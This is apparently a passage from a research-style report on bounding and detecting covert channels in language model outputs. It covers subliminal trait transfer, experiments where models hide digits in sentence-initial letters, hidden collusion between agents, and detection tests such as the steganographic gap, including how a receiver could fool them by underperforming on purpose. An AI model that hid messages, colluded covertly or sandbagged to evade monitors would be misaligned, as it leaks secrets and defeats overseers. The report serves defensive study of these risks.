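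An earlier version of the same model would also predict the text well, but it may have memorised the same secrets from shared training data. A model from another developer is less likely to have seen those secrets, but its predictions will be worse, which loosens the limit. A company could also train its own reference on past reviews, but the reference could learn the secret if those reviews already leaked it.

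If the company doesn't know which of several references predicts best, it can average the probabilities they give to each whole answer. The surprisal of an answer under the average of k references is at most log₂ k bits more than under the best one, so averaging four adds at most 2 bits per answer. The secret must not be available to any of the references.

Detecting that a model has changed is harder, because a reference model with the same altered output patterns won't reveal the change. Detection therefore depends partly on how easily one model picks up another's patterns.

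### Signals that nobody designed

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference, such as liking owls, and had it write number sequences. They then trained a student model on the numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the student picked up the preference as long as both models came from the same base model.

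This shows that a hidden trait can shift a model's output on an unrelated subject, and that the text can carry the trait to another model without anyone designing a code. It is much weaker evidence of how fast a model could leak a password. A typical experiment uses 10,000 number sequences to convey a choice of one animal from ten, which is 3.3 bits. The receiver also has to train a model to read the message.

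The signal is concentrated in a few tokens. Schrodi and colleagues traced it to "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), the top five tokens in a sequence accounted for about 67 to 71% of the difference in likelihood between a biased and a neutral model.

Some of the signal lies simply in how often each number appears. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies. In small Pythia models, the replacement numbers still transferred 40 to 92% as much of the preference as the originals did. In OLMo models, they transferred 5 to 36%. An overseer could find such a shift by counting numbers, but would need a teacher without the trait for comparison, which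 is a demanding requirement. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) makes the same point about divergence tokens, since finding them takes alternative versions of the teacher, which a defender who doesn't know the attacker's aim may not have.

The hidden message can be more complex than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to compute an arbitrary numerical function, the output of a small random neural network. They then trained a student on unrelated text from the teacher, along with the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. The student's answers explained 38% of the variation in the function's values, compared with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for a simple linear fit. Students trained on the text alone learned the right answer format but explained none of the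 variation.

This matters to any service that returns token probabilities along with its text, because a limit based on the entropy of the words doesn't cover those probabilities. A company that doesn't need to return them should leave them out. Words alone can still transfer a good deal. In another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, training on a teacher's ordinary answers to unrelated questions raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%.

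Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. In their tests, the effect was strongest for add-ons of medium size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also mostly disappeared when the student's system prompt differed between training and testing.

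Tang and colleagues later produced the effect while training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reproduced it in eight new tasks. The effect seems fragile, but the claim that it depends on LoRA is probably too strong.

Nief and colleagues also varied the teacher's temperature. A love of cats transferred best with greedy decoding, while a love of eagles transferred better at higher temperatures. They suggest that greedy decoding helps transfer when the teacher strongly favours one of the telltale digits, and that sampling helps when the preference is spread over several. Greedy decoding has a similar effect in the synonym example, where it amplifies a preference that changes the top word and erases one that doesn't. A company therefore can't assume that greedy decoding will remove this kind of signal.

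Tang and colleagues found that the effect can cross between models but becomes much weaker, which bears on whether a different base model makes a safe reference. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every comparison student, and how much its probability of naming the animal typically rose in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Typical rise in those cases |
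|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports weaker transfer between different models. A reference model from another family, preferably one not trained on the suspect model's text, is therefore a reasonable choice for detecting changed habits.

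### What models have managed when asked

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) gave an early argument for why models might start to signal. If agents get more reward by cooperating against the rules, and lose reward only if caught, then hidden cooperation brings more reward than honest behaviour or open cooperation. Training could therefore favour it even if no one meant to build a deceptive model. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, passed on a secret in at most 26% of attempts.

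More recent models do better with short messages. Karpov (2026), in *NEST*, asked 34 models to answer an everyday question while spelling out a number sequence in the first letters of their sentences, using a code given in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, getting every digit right in 54% of trials with eight digits and in none with sixteen. When all eight numbers were single digits, it made no mistakes. Another Claude model, which read the answers without knowing the method, detected about 1% of the single-digit messages.

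Eight freely chosen digits would carry 8 × log₂ 10 = 26.6 bits, about a fifth of the 120 bits in a code review. The messages in the test carried less because the numbers in each sequence rose in equal steps. Only three such sequences of eight single digits exist (0 to 7, 1 to 8 and 2 to 9), and choosing among them conveys 1.6 bits. The result shows that a model can begin eight sentences with prescribed letters and still sound natural, but not that it can send any 26-bit message.

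Karpov also tested whether models could use the hidden letters to work through a problem. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had to solve maths problems or mazes this way while answering an unrelated question. No combination of model and problem type succeeded in more than 11% of trials, and most never succeeded. Writing 400 full stops before the answer worked better. But a model can leak a password just by copying it, without reasoning in secret, and copying is closer to the task that models did well.

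The tests probably underestimate what a determined developer could achieve. Karpov prompted the models without training them and mostly used one hiding method. Some failures were refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 returned empty answers, while GPT-5.2 refused and then partly complied in 6 of 644 trials. Average accuracy on the number task also rose across three versions of Claude Opus, from 43% to 45% to 55%, and newer models have come out since.

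Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that agents with ordinary software tools can already set up hidden channels that a monitor reading their messages can't detect. The main remaining obstacle, they found, is agreeing on a scheme without prior contact.

A company shouldn't lower its estimate of the possible leak just because a model did badly on such a test. The entropy and surprisal limits don't depend on the model's skill, so they will still hold for a more skilled model.

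### Comparing two readers

A company without a good reference model can look for signs that someone is reading a hidden message. Anwar and colleagues call their comparison of two readers, mentioned earlier, the steganographic gap. The reader without the code is a "sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability to the receiver. The overseer sets both a task with known answers, and they attempt it with and without the suspicious text. If I_rec is the improvement in the receiver's score from seeing the text, and I_sen the improvement in the sentinel's, then

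gap = I_rec − I_sen

normalised gap = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

The normalised gap is the share of the useful information that only the receiver can extract. It is zero if the receiver and the sentinel benefit equally, and one if the sentinel gets nothing.

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to keep track of a coin while calling heads "Sun" or "East" and tails "Moon" or "West". Its own notes improved its accuracy by 52 percentage points. A sentinel that had never learned the codewords gained about 4 points from the same notes, so the normalised gap was 0.92. A sentinel that knew only "Sun" and "Moon" gained 37 points, which reduced the gap to 0.29. Giving a sentinel more time to think also reduced the gap, because it sometimes worked out the code.

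The test's main advantage is that it can detect a hiding scheme that leaves the distribution of text unchanged, as long as the receiver uses the message. However, the overseer has to guess what the message is about. Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words but not the digits in some reasoning about maths problems. The gap was near zero when the task was to find the answer, but large when it was to spot remarks about being in an evaluation.

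They acknowledge other ways the test can give a wrong result. A sentinel that is less capable than the receiver can produce a gap even when there is no hidden message. A receiver can hide a real gap by doing badly on purpose, or by acting on the message only after the test is over.

Another of their experiments shows why a leak could escape the test. They trained a model to summarise loan applications in a more negative tone for English applicants, whom the biased training data always rejected. An ordinary model could infer the likely decision from the tone just as well, so there was no positive gap. By their definition, information that any capable reader can extract isn't steganographic, but it is still a leak for a company that wants to keep it private.

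Neither model could tell the applicant's nationality from the summary, even though the trained model had learned to vary its summaries by nationality. A model can evidently write a signal without being able to read it. The code-review company can't test the outside receiver, so it would have to test the suspect model instead, and that model might be unable to read its own signal.

The gap also doesn't measure how many bits are hidden, because one bit that settles the answer to the task can produce a large gap, while thousands of irrelevant bits produce none. A positive gap is a reason to investigate, but a gap of zero can't replace a limit on capacity.

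In *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, Denamganaï (2026) adds that a gap shows only that someone could decode a message, and that the intended partner may never act on it. He instead proposes rewording a message without changing its meaning and replaying it to the partner and to an outsider in the same role. If the partner's actions change more than the outsider's, the partner was probably responding to the exact wording.

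He tried this in a simulated market where the first letter of a message told another seller whether to hold or lower its price. With the code, the partner's actions changed by 0.59 more than the outsider's, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Without it, the difference stayed between −0.10 and −0.01. A monitor that read only the first seller's messages found nothing in any of the 50 markets.

The method can't detect a code based on the choice among equally good answers, because rewording an answer preserves its meaning. The overseer must also be able to replay the partner's prompts. A company can do this with its own agents, but not with an outsider who reads its review comments.

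### Why decoder accuracy overstates a closed channel

A company testing a model or a sampler may want to express the results as a capacity. A common method is to hide random bits in the text, have a decoder guess them, and measure the fraction a that it gets right. The capacity per bit sent is then estimated as 1 − h(a), where h is the binary entropy function. This estimate is too low if the text carries information that a weak decoder misses, and too high on average if the text carries none.

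If the text carries no information, the decoder is guessing and should be right half the time, which gives a capacity of zero. But in a limited number of trials, the score will usually fall slightly above or below one half. Metere points out that the formula gives a small positive capacity in either case, so the errors can't cancel out. Near one half,

1 − h(a) ≈ 2.885 (a − 0.5)²

With N independent trials on a channel that carries nothing, (a − 0.5)² averages 1/(4N), so the formula gives an average of 0.72/N bits, or 0.0072 bits for 100 trials. If the company applied this figure to each of the 3 million tokens its assistant writes in a day, it would report a nonexistent leak of 2.7 kilobytes, or 42 encryption keys.

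Metere instead estimates the mutual information from a table of how often each guess occurred with each hidden bit value. If the decoder always makes the same guess, the estimate is exactly zero, whatever its accuracy. When he tested his filter's synonym and grammar rules, the decoder was right 51.6% of the time. The accuracy formula would give 0.0007 bits for that result, but he measured zero.

If the guesses vary, the estimate of mutual information has the same upward bias of about 0.72/N. Metere subtracts this amount with the Miller–Madow correction, but then replaces negative results with zero. Replacing them brings back roughly half the bias on a closed channel with random guesses, because it removes only the negative errors. The company should keep the negative values when it averages several tests, and publish an interval with the result.
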